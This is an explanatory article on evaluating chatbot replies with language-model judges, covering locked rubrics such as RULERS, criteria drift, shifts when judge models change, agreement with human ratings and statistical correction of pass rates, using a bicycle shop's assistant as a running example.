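Changing the meaning of a prompt can affect scores on some criteria more than others. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro rescore about 1,500 assistant replies with a stricter prompt, which told it to keep the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when torn between two. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell by 0.152 for helpfulness and by 0.043 for complexity, but rose by 0.025 for verbosity.

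A weak judge may instead barely respond to the rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 health conversations and had a language model rewrite a criterion for each so that it meant the opposite. The verdict should have flipped, but it did so for only 16.8% of the replies written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. Some of the rewritten criteria may have been faulty, and the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was small and is now old. Still, the shop could easily run the same test. If the judge gives the same verdict when the criterion is reversed to reward promising an unconfirmed date, it isn't using the criterion.

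### How RULERS locks a rubric

RULERS is a scoring method that Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built around a locked rubric. It leaves the judge model itself untouched and works in six steps:

1. **Write the checklist.** A language model converts the written rubric into a checklist, which had 20 items in the published runs. The judge will mark each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). For the shop, an item under acknowledged uncertainty might be "states whether the delivery date is confirmed".
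2. **Attach evidence rules.** Each item gets a rule for what the judge must cite. A specific claim needs a quotation from one sentence, while organisation needs a passage from a paragraph. Tone needs a short statement about the whole text, with representative quotations. Items that no quotation could settle get lower confidence or go to a person.
3. **Serialise and hash the bundle.** The software writes the checklist, anchors and evidence rules out in a fixed format and computes a hash, a short string calculated from the contents. Changing one word produces a different hash, so anyone can check whether two scores came from the same bundle.
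4. **Apply it unchanged.** The software numbers the sentences of each text, and the judge marks every item. The points earned are divided by the maximum and mapped onto the scale for that criterion. With five items marked 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, a text earns 6 of 10 points. On a scale from 1 to 5 that is 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4, which rounds to 3.
5. **Check the quotations.** A program confirms that each quotation occurs in the place the judge cited.
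6. **Calibrate.** A regression fitted on 200 human-scored texts combines the criterion scores into one number. The software then matches positions in the two distributions. A text whose number is higher than 70% of the calibration texts' numbers gets the human score found at the same position. Both adjustments then stay fixed.

The fifth step catches invented quotations, but a person still has to decide whether a real one supports the mark.

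The checklist must be locked because converting a rubric into a checklist doesn't give the same result every time. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o convert each rubric three times. Every checklist had 20 items, but for the summary rubric, the number of items that required a quoted sentence averaged 11.7 with a standard deviation of 7.2. One of the three checklists for the essay rubric also contained an item that the rubric didn't support. Someone should read the checklist before locking it, because locking it with a hash also preserves any errors.

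The bundle also leaves out the judge model, its settings and the calibration. If the shop used RULERS, it would need to record those too, ideally under a second hash.

### What the tests of RULERS found

Hong and colleagues tested whether a rubric's presentation matters by giving GPT-4o-mini the original rubrics, reordered copies and reworded copies. With RULERS, weighted kappa with human scores stayed fairly steady across the three versions. It shifted more with methods that put the raw rubric straight into the prompt, although the difference was smaller on the dataset with the simplest rubric. Steady agreement with human scores doesn't guarantee steady scores, however, as the results for GPT-4o with reversed anchors showed.

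The authors also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives weighted kappa with its standard error.

| | Essays (ASAP 2.0) | Summaries (SummHF) | Learners' essays (DREsS) | Text from data (WebNLG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RULERS | 0.708 ± 0.006 | 0.398 ± 0.031 | 0.529 ± 0.020 | 0.614 ± 0.029 |
| Without locking | 0.677 ± 0.045 | 0.341 ± 0.031 | 0.506 ± 0.023 | 0.548 ± 0.041 |
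| Without evidence | 0.683 ± 0.041 | 0.374 ± 0.026 | 0.509 ± 0.022 | 0.561 ± 0.032 |
| Without matching to human scores | 0.657 ± 0.060 | 0.340 ± 0.021 | 0.491 ± 0.023 | 0.504 ± 0.019 |

Every removal lowered kappa on every dataset, which is some evidence that each part helps, but the individual differences are weak evidence. Without locking, kappa on essays fell by 0.031, which is less than the standard error of the lower figure. The fall of 0.066 on WebNLG is about 1.3 times the combined standard error, if the two errors are independent.

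The name "without locking" is also slightly misleading. In that condition, the judge interpreted the raw rubric afresh for each text, so the comparison tests the value of a fixed checklist. The hash can't improve a score because it only shows that something has changed.

Calibration doesn't explain all of RULERS' advantage. With the same 200-example adjustment, the kappa of a judge that simply read the rubric and returned one score rose from 0.458 to 0.541 on essays, still far below RULERS' 0.708. On summaries, the adjusted judge reached 0.366, too close to RULERS' 0.398 to tell which is better.

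It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to the shop. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models, all far behind current ones, and only GPT-4o-mini was used in the removal tests. None of the four datasets is dialogue, and a two-sentence reply about a tyre has much less to quote than an essay does. Having people score 200 replies is also a lot of work for a bicycle shop. Halving that number barely changed kappa on essays (0.702) but lowered it to 0.339 on summaries.

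### Why people want to change their criteria

People often don't know what they want until they read the replies, but locking a rubric beforehand assumes that they do. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automatic checks. They worked with a prompt for extracting names and other entities from 100 tweets, and graded its outputs as good or bad.

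Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of fault, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. Another couldn't decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

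Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before judging some outputs. Their study covered nine people and one extraction task, so it can't show how much criteria for conversation would change, but the conclusion seems right. For example, the shop's staff might not think to forbid "our courier is usually very reliable" until an assistant writes it in place of an answer.

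Drift can reflect lower standards rather than learning. The people who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have discovered what they needed, or they may have settled for what the model could manage. Similarly, after reading fifty replies that say "Delivery times may vary", the shop's staff could start to find the phrase acceptable. One participant reported giving a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so human reference labels can also be wrong because a grader stuck to an old standard.

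The shop can meet both needs by revising the rubric and locking it at different times. It could draft the rubric while reading old conversations, freeze it as v1.0, and leave it unchanged during any comparison. Staff would list new faults and why each one matters, then consider them together for the next version. If a criterion changes meaning, people also have to rerate the reference replies for it, because the old labels were based on the earlier meaning.

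### What happens when the judge model changes

A team that never changes its criteria may still have to replace its judge, because providers retire models. Different judges can use the same scale very differently. Rao and Callison-Burch scored OpenAI's research assistant against a fixed set of criteria, and it received 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash.

Moving to a newer model from the same company can matter almost as much. The essay audit had old and new judges score the same 977 Portuguese student essays from 0 to 1,000:

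| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Two of the five were toward leniency, and Claude Sonnet moved first one way and then the other, so the results don't support the common belief that newer judges are stricter. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so changes in its software may account for part of the shifts.

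In Li's study, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge of assistant replies raised the average score by 0.064 for helpfulness and 0.072 for verbosity, and lowered it by 0.008 for correctness. These shifts are modest, but the two judges gave the same helpfulness score to only 64% of the replies.

A replacement isn't necessarily more accurate either. Yang and colleagues compared judges with human verdicts on four datasets. None of their nine comparisons between successive releases of the MiniMax model showed a significant gain. Among Qwen3 models, only the step from the smallest to the next size up gave a reliable gain. A developer with a working judge may have little reason to upgrade until the provider forces the change.

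### Detecting a change that nobody announced

Some model names are aliases that a provider can point at a new model without notice. If the shop's average then falls, the assistant may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. Li's solution is to have the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of old replies with human labels. Since the replies and labels stay the same, any lasting change in the gap between the labels and the judge's scores must come from the judge.

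A common way to decide whether the gap has moved is to run a significance test after every new score, but each test is another chance for a false alarm. In Li's simulations, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a set of bets, each that the judge has become stricter, or more lenient, on one criterion. Each stake starts at 1, grows when a rescored reply fits the prediction and shrinks when it doesn't. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 and triggers a false alarm is at most 1%. Five criteria and two directions make ten bets, so the risk of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. The measured false-alarm rate was 3%.

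Detection depends heavily on how often the judge rescores the old replies. With 200 labelled replies and one rescoring for every five new replies, the method detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 simulated runs, typically after about 500 new replies. With 50 labelled replies and one rescoring for every twenty new replies, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs.

A small team could rescore the same batch each month and compare the averages. In the essay audit, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five judge changes most of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100.

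### A bridging run

Suppose the shop launches a new assistant in the same month that it moves from v1.0 to v1.1, with a new judge and a stricter anchor for acknowledged uncertainty. The old assistant averaged 0.71 under v1.0, and the new one averages 0.69 under v1.1. On a chart, quality seems to have dropped by 0.02.

To check, the shop scores the old assistant's saved replies again under v1.1. This is a bridging run, and it gives 0.64.

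| | v1.0 | v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| New assistant | not scored | 0.69 |

The old replies are identical in both columns, so their scores fell by 0.07 because of the new rubric version. Under v1.1, the new assistant scores 0.05 higher than the old one. The apparent drop of 0.02 is this 0.05 improvement minus the 0.07 lost to the rubric change.

For this to work, both assistants have to answer the same questions, and the judge has to see the courier's records as they were when each assistant replied. The shop also needs enough questions. If the difference between the two assistants' scores on a question has a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the average difference over 200 questions is 0.25/√200, or about 0.018, so an improvement of 0.05 would be fairly secure. With 20 questions it would be about 0.056, and the shop couldn't tell whether the assistant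 had improved.

The improvement also depends on what v1.1 rewards. If staff tightened the anchor after reading the old assistant's mistakes, v1.1 would tend to penalise the old assistant most. The shop can test for this by filling the empty cell, the new assistant's score under the old version, while the old judge is still available. A score of 0.76 would mean the improvement is the same under both versions. A score of 0.70 would mean the new assistant is slightly worse by the old standard and better only by the new one. Waiting is risky because the provider may withdraw the judge, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 halfway through the essay audit.

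A new version often doesn't lower every reply's score by the same amount, so adding 0.07 to 0.69 and plotting the new assistant at 0.76 on the old chart isn't a safe substitute for that step. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) checked whether the shift was constant on a benchmark from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. For seven systems measured on both the old and the new version, the gaps between systems were about a fifth wider on the new one, on a logarithmic scale, which adding a constant can't correct.

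If rescoring every old reply is impractical, the shop can rescore a fixed sample of good, middling and bad ones. Educational testing uses the same idea. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that two forms of a test can share a scale if they have some questions or test-takers in common. (Testing specialists also call these anchors, but they are unrelated to the anchors in a rubric.) In the essay audit, adjusting each judge with 100 human-scored essays reduced the false 133-point decline to 0.1 points on average, though any single adjustment was typically off by about 7 points.

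### When a bridge fails

A bridge corrects a shift in the average score, but a new judge can also rank the replies differently or stop distinguishing between them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found all three problems when old and new judges scored the same machine-learning research proposals.

Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, and it was more lenient on weak, middling and strong proposals alike. Adjusting the scores by a constant would correct most of this shift on average, though not for each proposal. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. These differences largely cancelled out in the average, so a bridging run would have shown almost no shift even though the ranking had changed considerably.

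Mistral-Small 3.2 was the worst case, giving 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It wrote a different and specific justification for each, so a person who read only the justifications would probably not have noticed. No adjustment to the scores can recover the differences between proposals with the same score.

Zhang and Yang propose using about 200 requests to test a new judge on a small reference set before relying on it. If more than half of its scores fall on one value, or if it barely separates good items from bad ones, the developer shouldn't use it. If the ranking changes more than it does when one judge scores the set twice, the developer should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If only the average has changed, calibration is enough.

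The authors chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data, then applied them unchanged to the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The result was a recommendation to calibrate. On a larger set, the two judges had placed a proposal on opposite sides of a cut-off in 33% of cases, and calibration reduced this to 19%.

The shop would have to run the test on its own conversations, because Mistral-Small 3.2 still distinguished between good and bad items when it scored code reviews. It would also need a different threshold, because a good assistant might deserve a 1 for relevance on most replies. On a three-level scale, more than half of the scores could then fall on one value even if the judge were working properly. A fairer check would compare the new judge's spread of scores with the old judge's on the same replies.

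## How closely do the scores match human ratings?

Freezing the rubric and watching for drift keeps the shop's scores comparable, but a judge can be consistently wrong, so people have to rate the same replies to check its scores. Researchers who compared the two sets of ratings report everything from almost no agreement to about as much as two people have with each other. Much of the difference seems to come from what they asked the judge.

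### LLM-Rubric and satisfaction with a help desk

*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 as a judge of conversations about Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so its raw accuracy is now mostly of historical interest.

Five versions of an assistant each talked to simulated users about 50 topics, which produced 250 conversations. Three annotators from a pool of 24 rated each conversation, and 741 sets of ratings passed a quality check. Thirteen of the annotators then held 223 conversations with three of the versions and rated those too. The conversations with simulated users served as training data, and those with the annotators served as the final test.

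The rubric had nine questions. One asked how satisfied the annotator would be as the user, on a scale from 1 to 4. The other eight covered naturalness, four aspects of the assistant's sources and citations, redundancy, concision, and whether the number of turns suited the problem.

When asked directly about satisfaction, the judge predicted annotators' ratings of real conversations less accurately than guessing the average training rating every time. The judge's root-mean-square error (a typical error that gives large misses extra weight) was 1.19 points, compared with 0.82 for the constant guess. The correlation between the judge's answers and the annotators' ratings was 0.11.

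The annotators also used the scale in very different ways, so no single score could suit them all. Hashemi and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to predict how a particular annotator would rate a conversation, using the judge's answers as its input. It works as follows:

1. The judge answers each of the nine questions in a separate request, and the software records the probability of every possible answer, not just the likeliest.
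2. These probabilities, about three dozen in all, form a list, x.
3. The network's first layer computes z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x]). W₁ contains weights shared by all annotators, W₁ᵃ contains adjustments for annotator a, the added 1 allows for a constant, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. A second layer does the same to z₁ with its own weights and produces z₂.
4. A final set of weights, again partly shared and partly personal, turns z₂ into a probability for each rating that annotator a could give.
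5. The prediction is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% for the ratings 1 to 4 give a prediction of 2.9.

The network first learned to predict the annotators' answers to all nine questions, then trained further on satisfaction alone. The table shows how well each method predicted satisfaction in the real conversations.

| Method | Error | Correlation |
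|---|---|---|
| Judge's likeliest answer | 1.186 | 0.106 |
| Judge's average answer, weighted by probability | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Same guess every time | 0.82 | – |
| Network using the satisfaction question only | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| Network using all nine questions | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| Network that also sees the annotator's own answers to the other eight | 0.289 | 0.717 |

The narrower questions clearly helped, but it is hard to say by how much, because an error of 0.42 and a correlation of 0.35 don't fit together. The satisfaction ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.80. If both figures cover the same ratings, a correlation of 0.35 means an error of at least 0.80 × √(1 − 0.35²), or 0.75, and an error of 0.42 would need a correlation of at least 0.85. The paper uses the error to estimate that the method explains about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction, but the correlation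 implies about 12%. The correlation is the more cautious figure to use, and by that measure the method improves on a very poor judge but is still a weak predictor.

The last row of the table is more encouraging for rubrics. With an annotator's answers to the other eight questions as input, the network predicted that person's satisfaction with a correlation of 0.72. The questions evidently covered much of what mattered to the annotators, and the main weakness was the judge's answers.

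Those answers varied in quality. The next table shows the correlation with the annotators' ratings for each question, first for the judge alone and then for a version of the network tuned to that question.

| Question | Judge alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Do claims have citations? | 0.347 | 0.511 |
| Are the best sources cited? | 0.191 | 0.387 |
| Does the assistant sound natural? | 0.177 | 0.318 |
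| Do the citations support the claims? | 0.166 | 0.494 |
| Is the user satisfied overall? | 0.143 | 0.350 |
| Could the sources answer the user's questions? | 0.140 | 0.265 |
| Is the number of turns appropriate? | 0.059 | 0.249 |
| Are the replies concise? | 0.057 | 0.318 |
| Is the conversation free of redundancy? | 0.030 | 0.279 |

The judge matched human ratings best on whether claims had citations, which a reader can check by looking. Its scores for concision and redundancy were close to useless.

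The network raised the correlation for concision from 0.06 to 0.32, but it must have done so mostly by using the answers to other questions and each annotator's habits, rather than the judge's concision rating. The result therefore predicts what someone would say about concision more than it measures concision. If the bicycle shop's calibrated concision score fell, the cause might be a change in some other quality that tends to accompany concise replies.

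The network also depends on single questions, which is a little worrying. Removing the question about whether claims had citations cut the correlation for satisfaction from 0.350 to 0.075, even though three other questions about sources remained. Removing the question about redundancy made almost no difference.

### CHARM-100 and a newer judge

Rao and Callison-Burch tested a much newer judge, Gemini 3 Flash, on CHARM-100, their benchmark of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Each has instructions to the chatbot, one user message and one reply. The topics range from tax to aquariums, and the replies are 9 to 497 words long.

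The benchmark deliberately includes replies that do well on one criterion and badly on another, such as wrong answers that sound natural and correct answers that sound robotic. A judge with a strong halo effect should do badly on these. The 28 replies labelled inaccurate include some with invented laws or studies and some with one subtle error in otherwise sound advice.

The table compares the judge's verdicts with the reference labels. Kappa is quadratic-weighted for the four graded criteria and unweighted for factual accuracy and response length, so it isn't comparable between the two groups. The last column gives the kappa between the reference labels and a second round of annotation, which covered 50 of the conversations.

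| Criterion | Exact agreement | Within one level | Judge's kappa | Second annotation's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 87.0% | – | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Response length | 81.0% | – | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Naturalness | 58.0% | 93.0% | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Satisfaction | 42.0% | 85.0% | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Specificity | 39.5% | 86.4% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Helpfulness | 38.0% | 85.0% | 0.63 | 0.78 |

On the graded criteria, the judge was often wrong but seldom by much. It tended to be lenient, and its total scores averaged 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. It still ranked the replies well, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between its totals and those calculated from the labels. A developer could therefore use this judge to sort replies from worst to best, but would need to adjust for its leniency before relying on a fixed pass mark such as 0.7.

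Gemini 3 Flash scored 81% on response length, but it missed most of the verbose replies. Of the 100 replies, 66 were labelled just right, 20 too brief and 14 too verbose, so a judge that always answered "just right" would score 66%. Gemini 3 Flash identified 14 of the 20 brief replies (70%) but only 2 of the 14 verbose ones (14%). To reach 81 correct verdicts, it must also have recognised 65 of the 66 that were just right. It would therefore be little help to a shop that wanted to stop its assistant from rambling.

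These figures don't measure agreement with people, because the labels are synthetic too. The second round of annotation followed the written guidelines without access to the first labels. On factual accuracy and response length, it agreed with the first labels about as well as the judge did, so some of the judge's apparent errors on those two criteria may be errors in the labels.

### Concrete questions and broad impressions

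Agreement is highest in studies that ask narrow questions. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) collected 452 spoken conversations in which an assistant eventually made a mistake. The person who recorded each conversation then wrote yes-or-no criteria specific to its last reply, such as "Avoids mentioning leather products", for a total of 1,712 criteria.

Human graders applied the criteria to replies from two assistants, and six language models judged the text of the same replies. Agreement with the human grades ranged from a kappa of 0.77 for the weakest judge to 0.87 for the best, o4 Mini.

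A model judge can be less reliable on whole replies than on single criteria. Replies in this benchmark have nearly four criteria on average, and a reply passes only if it meets all of its criteria. The judge agreed with the human graders on about 93% of individual criteria. If its errors were independent, it would get every criterion right for about 76% of replies. Some of those errors wouldn't change the overall result, since a reply that fails two criteria still fails if the judge notices only one of the failures.

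King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, had a judge answer both narrow and broad questions about conversations between coding assistants and simulated users. On the narrow question of whether an assistant's message sought information about the problem, the judge's kappa with human annotation was 0.87.

For the broad questions, another judge rated whole conversations from 1 to 3 for naturalness and coherence. On 360 conversations, its weighted kappa with human ratings was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. To make coherence more definite, the authors had split it into two tests: whether each of the assistant's turns followed from what came before, and whether its turns together led towards a solution. But each test still requires an opinion about an entire conversation, so the split probably didn't make the judge's task much easier.

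Even a kappa of 0.51 can be enough for comparing systems. King and Flanigan tested twelve combinations of language model and assistant software. Among pairs whose human ratings differed significantly, the judge matched the human ordering in all 42 pairs for naturalness and 43 of 51 for coherence. Errors on single conversations partly cancel out when scores are averaged over 30 of them. A shop could use a judge like this to choose between two assistants, but would need to be much more careful about using it to pick out individual bad replies.

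In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026) recorded medical students practising consultations in which other students played the patient and the examiner. GPT-4o-mini then scored the transcripts on a checklist of things the student doctor should do, such as asking about allergies. The paper compares these scores with the examiners' using the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between numerical ratings in which 1 is perfect agreement and values around 0 mean none. The correlation was 0.41, but it rose to 0.85 in exercises that involved only talking to a patient, without medical documents to interpret.

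The judge was less dependable on how the conversations read. Its ratings correlated with the average human rating at only 0.08 for naturalness, 0.46 for fluency and 0.76 for coherence. These figures come from 12 conversations, so they are very uncertain.

None of these studies is a clean test of narrow questions against broad ones. They used different judges, conversations and measures of agreement, and even the two kappas of 0.87 come from different tasks. Rao and Callison-Burch came closest to a controlled comparison when they had one judge apply 27 yes-or-no criteria to students' chemistry answers. The judge's kappa with the human grader was 0.93 on whether a student had mentioned a higher core charge. On whether a student had given a partial explanation of another point, the judge matched the grader on only 5 of 32 answers, and kappa was −0.39. The judge tended to give credit where the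 grader hadn't. A yes-or-no scale isn't enough to make a question concrete, because the judge may still have to decide how much explanation counts as "partial".

Some broad questions work reasonably well. Naturalness had the highest kappa of the graded criteria on CHARM-100. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) also got good results with a fairly broad question, whether a voice model had behaved as its assigned role. They had pairs of models talk for a minute, for instance as doctor and patient, and gave the transcripts to Claude Opus 5. Five human experts assessed 140 of the performances, and the judge matched their majority verdict on 89.3% of them.

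This evidence favours replacing impressions with specific checks in the bicycle shop's rubric where possible. For example, "States whether the courier has confirmed the date" should give more reliable scores than "handles uncertainty well". Voice is harder to break into checks. The shop could ask whether a reply uses a technical term without explaining it, but a reply can pass every such check and still sound unfriendly.

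### What a judge can be held to when people disagree

Human disagreement limits how closely any judge can match one person's ratings. Suppose each rating is the sum of a value that everyone shares and an independent personal error, and that two people's ratings have a correlation of r. Then r is the proportion of the variation in ratings that comes from the shared value. A judge that always gave the shared value would have a correlation of √r with one person's ratings, which is the highest any judge could reach. If r is 0.36, that maximum is 0.60.

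Averaging several people's ratings raises the limit because their errors partly cancel out. With k raters, it becomes

√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

With three raters and r = 0.36, the limit is 0.79. A judge with a correlation of 0.55 would be close to the limit for one rater but well below the limit for three. A judge's agreement with people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the people agreed with each other.

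In the French study, two people rated each of the 12 conversations and hardly agreed. Their intraclass correlation was 0.13 for naturalness, −0.13 for fluency and −0.04 for coherence. If these values are accurate, the raters shared almost no opinion for a judge to match, so the judge's correlation of 0.76 for coherence is more likely to come from luck, or from one or two unusual conversations, than from skill. Its rank correlation, which extreme scores affect less, was only 0.45. But 12 conversations are too few to establish that people disagree about coherence in general. If these conversations were similarly coherent, for example, even careful raters would show little agreement on which were better.

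In the study by Kim and colleagues, the judge matched the experts' majority verdict on 89.3% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another on 77% to 88%. This doesn't show that the judge was better than a human expert, because a majority verdict is easier to match than one person's. If each expert were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, two experts would agree on 82% of cases. The majority of five would be right on 99%, and a sixth expert of the same quality would match that majority on 89%. The judge was therefore about as good as one more expert, which is still impressive. It did less well when the possible answers were "yes", "partly" and "no", because the experts chose "partly" 40% less often than it did.

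People's disagreements aren't always errors. In LLM-Rubric, removing the weights specific to each annotator lowered the correlation for satisfaction from 0.350 to 0.198, so the annotators must have differed in consistent ways that the network could learn. On the synthetic conversations, Hashemi and colleagues found that knowing an annotator's habits helped more than knowing how other annotators had rated the same conversation. The ordinary network, which had only GPT-3.5's answers and the annotator's habits, predicted that person's satisfaction with a correlation of 0.40. A network with the other annotators' ratings but without the annotator-specific weights reached 0.36.

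When raters consistently apply different standards, averaging their ratings can produce a standard that none of them holds. If one person gives a reply 2 out of 4 and another gives it 4, the average of 3 matches neither opinion. Hashemi and colleagues suggest choosing a set of trusted raters and predicting their scores, either combined or separately. They add that the right way to combine scores depends on the purpose. For example, lawyers searching for relevant documents might want to review any document that at least one of them would consider relevant, whatever its average score.

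The shop should therefore decide whose opinion the judge is supposed to match. For voice, that is probably the owner, who chose the manner of speaking. For relevance, the customer is a better authority. Two members of staff could then rate the same 50 replies independently before anyone looks at the judge's scores. It's reasonable to expect the judge to agree with them where they agree with each other. When they disagree, the shop can discuss whether the anchor is vague or their tastes differ. Rewriting a vague anchor may settle the disagreement. If their tastes differ, the judge could at most be expected to match one of their scores, and the shop shouldn't count a difference from the other as an error.

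### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of how many replies are acceptable, as long as the shop knows how often it makes them. Call the true proportion of good replies π. The judge passes a proportion s of the good replies and a proportion f of the bad ones. Its overall pass rate, q, is then

q = πs + (1 − π)f

and solving for π gives

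π = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of the shop's replies, and a comparison with human labels shows that it passes 90% of good replies and 30% of bad ones. The true proportion of good replies is (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 83.3%. For 1,000 replies, the numbers work out like this:

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Judge fails | 83 | 117 | 200 |
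| Total | 833 | 167 | 1,000 |

The correction raises the figure because the judge wrongly fails 83 good replies but wrongly passes only 50 bad ones. For a lenient judge, the correction lowers the figure. On factual accuracy in CHARM-100, Gemini 3 Flash passed 70 of the 72 accurate replies and 11 of the 28 inaccurate ones, so it passed 81% of the replies when only 72% were accurate.

The formula corrects the total but not the individual verdicts. In the shop's case, 83 of the 200 failed replies are good, but the calculation doesn't identify which ones. For a criterion with three levels, the shop can apply the formula to one cut-off at a time, such as the proportion of replies that score 1. RULERS' calibration instead adjusts a whole range of scores.

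Judge errors also make improvements look smaller. If s and f are the same for both assistants, the measured difference between their pass rates is the true difference multiplied by s − f. With the shop's judge, an improvement of 10 percentage points would appear as 6.

### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The corrected figure is less precise than it looks, because the shop has to estimate s and f from a limited number of human labels. If those labels come from separate samples of good and bad replies, the standard error of π is approximately

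√( q(1 − q)/n + π²s(1 − s)/n_good + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/n_bad ) / (s − f)

Here n is the number of replies the judge scored, and n_good and n_bad are the numbers of good and bad replies with human labels. With 1,000 scored replies and 100 labelled replies of each kind, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 93%. An interval based on the raw pass rate alone would be 78% to 82%, which is far too narrow and doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

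Scoring 100,000 replies instead of 1,000 would barely narrow the interval, which would still be about 75% to 92%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. If the judge passed 70% of bad replies instead of 30%, s − f would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 and the interval would become about three times as wide.

An estimate above 100% or below 0% is a warning that either the sample was unrepresentative by chance or the judge's error rates have changed since the shop measured them. For example, if the shop's judge passed 95% of replies, the formula would give 108%.

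When the shop can label replies from the current batch, it can use a simpler method. Staff take random samples of the replies the judge passed and of those it failed, and find what proportion of each is good. In the example, these proportions would be about 94% and 42%, and weighting them by the pass rate gives 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.42, or about 83% again. With 100 labels from each group, the standard error is 2.3 points, roughly half as large. But these proportions change whenever the assistant gets better or worse. Since s and f can carry over to a new batch, they are more useful when the shop can't label every batch.

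The judge's error rates carry over to a new batch only if it contains similar kinds of good and bad replies, and a new assistant can easily produce a different mix. Suppose the shop used the CHARM-100 judge to check length, and its old and new assistants both gave replies of the right length 80% of the time. The old assistant's other replies were all too brief, and the new one's are all too verbose. The judge misses 30% of brief replies but 86% of verbose ones. If it passes every faulty reply that it misses, its pass rate would rise from 85% to 96%, although the new assistant is no better. Correcting with the old error rates would still give 96% rather than the true 80%. The shop therefore needs fresh human labels for each new assistant, even if the rubric and judge haven't changed.

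## What does a relevance score measure?

"Relevant" can mean at least four things: that a reply answers the last question, fits the conversation so far, serves the user's goal, or leaves out unrelated material. A judge's relevance scores can match people's only if both are based on the same meaning. Judge prompts often combine several meanings. One prompt in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a single score from 0 to 10 for addressing the latest message, staying on topic and avoiding unnecessary details. It doesn't specify how to score a reply that does two of these well and the third badly.

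### Four readings, four replies

Suppose a customer tells the bicycle shop's assistant, "My rear tyre has split and I leave on a tour on Friday," and then asks, "Will the 700x32 tyre fit my rim, and can I have it by Thursday?" The courier hasn't confirmed Thursday, but the shop's own van could deliver tomorrow. Each of these replies fails one reading of relevance and passes the other three:

| Reply | Reading it fails |
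|---|---|
| "Our van can bring you a 700x28 tomorrow, and that fits your rim." | Last question: it answers nothing about the 700x32 |
| "Yes, the 700x32 fits, and our van could bring it tomorrow. Is it for the front or the rear?" | Conversation so far: the customer has already said |
| "Yes, the 700x32 fits. The courier hasn't confirmed Thursday yet." | Customer's goal: it offers no sure way to get the tyre before Friday |
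| "Yes, the 700x32 fits, and our van could bring it tomorrow. Helmets are 20% off this week." | Unrelated material: nobody mentioned helmets |

If the judge gave a point for each reading and averaged them, all four replies would score 0.75. But the third could make the customer miss the tour, while the fourth is a minor annoyance.

The shop's original relevance criterion has a similar problem, since a 0.5 can mean a skipped question or a change of subject. Separate criteria would settle which reading each score refers to:

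| Criterion | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the request | Deals with none of the customer's open questions | Deals with some of them | Deals with each one, by answering it, explaining why there is no answer yet, or asking for a detail the answer depends on |
| Fits the conversation | Contradicts or overlooks an earlier fact that changes the answer | Asks for something the customer has already said | Takes account of everything the customer has said that affects the reply |
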